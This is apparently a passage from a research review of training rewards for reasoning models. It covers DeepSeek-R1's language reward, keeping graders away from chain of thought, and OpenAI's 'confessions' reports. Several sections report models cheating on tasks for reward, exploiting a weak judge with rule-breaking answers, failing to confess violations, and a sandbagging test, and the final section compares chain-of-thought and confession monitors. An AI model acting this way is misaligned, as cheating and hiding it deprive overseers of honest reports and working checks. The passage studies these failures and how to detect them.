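Others have criticized the bias method's fixed steps. *ID Balancing* (2026) argues that they force a choice between reacting quickly and balancing precisely. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that the original rule did not keep the load well balanced in a model of brain scans, so its researchers made each step proportional to the imbalance and limited the size of the biases. Wang and colleagues had already tried proportional steps on their language model. This improved balance slightly but raised perplexity from 9.50 to between 9.51 and 9.53, so the best rule for balancing the load may not be the best one for the main task.

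### Keeping the reasoning in one language

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of DeepSeek's reasoning models. An earlier version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers therefore added a further reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

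DeepSeek's language reward reflects a belief that good reasoning is readable by people. The developers added it directly to the other rewards, so its weight is 1. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a tenth of the words in the model's reasoning are in the wrong language. Replacing those words earns another 0.1, which raises the average reward if accuracy falls by less than 10 percentage points. Because DeepSeek used GRPO, the language reward alone determined the update whenever the answers to a question tied on the other rewards.

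DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The share of words in the target language stayed stable with the reward, whereas the model mixed languages more and more during training without it. With the reward, performance was about the same on mathematics and slightly worse on programming. DeepSeek accepted this decline because people prefer reasoning they can read.

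The loss in performance can be larger in other cases. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that models trained on Chinese or German problems never kept to those languages when no language was required. A consistency reward raised the rate at which the German model kept to German to 99.9 per cent but reduced its performance. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model solved more mathematics problems when it could mix English and Chinese than when it was restricted to one language. *x1* (2026) found only a weak link between mixing and success. On a set of hard mathematics problems, answers that mixed languages more than before showed a net benefit of 0.85 per cent, compared with 0.11 per cent for those that mixed them less.

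Wang, Lange and Adel (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found instead that restricting models to Latin or Chinese characters notably improved their accuracy. They also found that the scripts in a model's reasoning closely match those that dominate its internal representations. The effect on accuracy may therefore depend on how well the model handles the required language. Earlier work reviewed in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) supports this, since asking for a particular language reduced accuracy most for languages with little training data. English and Chinese are the main languages in DeepSeek's training data, which may be why its model lost so little accuracy.

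These comparisons differ because some restrict the model to one language only at test time, which gives it no chance to adapt. DeepSeek's reward measures only which language the words are in, so reasoning that nobody can follow earns the full reward if all its words are in the right language. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned to use one language consistently, but not how much easier its reasoning became to read.

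### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The language reward applies directly to the reasoning. DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, and its harmlessness reward on both the reasoning and the summary.

Training a model against a judge of its written reasoning, or chain of thought, can change what the reasoning shows without changing what the model does. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that it does not give its automated graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. It did so by accident in some training runs, but its analysis found no clear damage, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

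### Rewarding a separate report

OpenAI has also tried rewarding a model for honesty in a separate text rather than in its reasoning. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report, called a confession, after answering a user. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model judges whether the report is complete and accurate.

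The reward for the report never affects the reward for the answer. If the model cheats on a task and reports it, it keeps whatever reward the answer received and gets a further reward for the honest report. OpenAI therefore does not need a weight to trade off answer quality against honest reporting.

The method depends on a belief that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* with a programming task on which an honest attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and cheating earns the reward 50 per cent of the time. Training on the answer's reward favours cheating. Suppose a report denying the cheating also convinces its judge 50 per cent of the time, while a report admitting it does so 90 per cent of the time because it can point to evidence. With separate rewards, cheating and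 admitting it earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 on average, compared with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for cheating and denying it.

If an admission instead cancelled the answer's reward, admitting would earn only 0.9, while denying would still earn 1. Keeping the two rewards separate thus protects the report's honesty. It also protects the answer, because if training credited the answer with the report's reward, the model could gain by making mistakes that are easy to confess.

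Although the answer and the report are rewarded separately, the same network writes both, so a training step that improves the report can also change later answers. Blocking the gradient, as An and colleagues did in their robot model, would prevent this. But Barak and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the network, because the report can draw on the internal results that produced the answer. OpenAI's two posts contain no figure for how training on reports affects the quality of answers.

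### What the reports revealed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it understates the share of violations that the model failed to confess. If half of the answers broke instructions, for example, that share would be 8.8 per cent.

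In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the reports. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, which the judge was bad at checking. The model being trained learned to get credit for answers that broke the rule, and the judge became worse at spotting them. But the reports became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. This is good evidence for the belief behind the method, at least for tasks where the judge can easily check a fault once the report points it out.

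The judge does not need to know whether the answer broke a rule, so developers can train reports alongside any task, not only on special tests of honesty, as Barak and colleagues point out. Because the judge can grade a report without this knowledge, the reward measures what convinces the judge, which may differ from the truth. The misses that OpenAI examined came mostly from confusion, such as unclear instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed, not from attempts to mislead.

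In a later training run, Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after training. Training made the model more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved, and changed its reports little when it had not. Reporting appeared to decline on one test, for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), but in most of the missed cases the model admitted giving wrong answers and did not say it had done so on purpose.

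The improvement could come from more thorough reports as well as more honest ones, because the judge also rewards completeness. Developers could distinguish the two by testing cases where the model would give a dishonest report without the training. If the training only made the model more thorough, the model should still hide what it hid before.

Confessions reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it, since the model keeps the reward it earned by cheating. Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with chain-of-thought monitoring. In tests of whether a monitor could detect what had influenced an answer, monitors that used confessions often did worse than those that read the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. The researchers note that these tests did not suit confessions, because many of the influences were not misbehaviour. Confessions can work when a model writes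 no chain of thought, but their fixed form may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.
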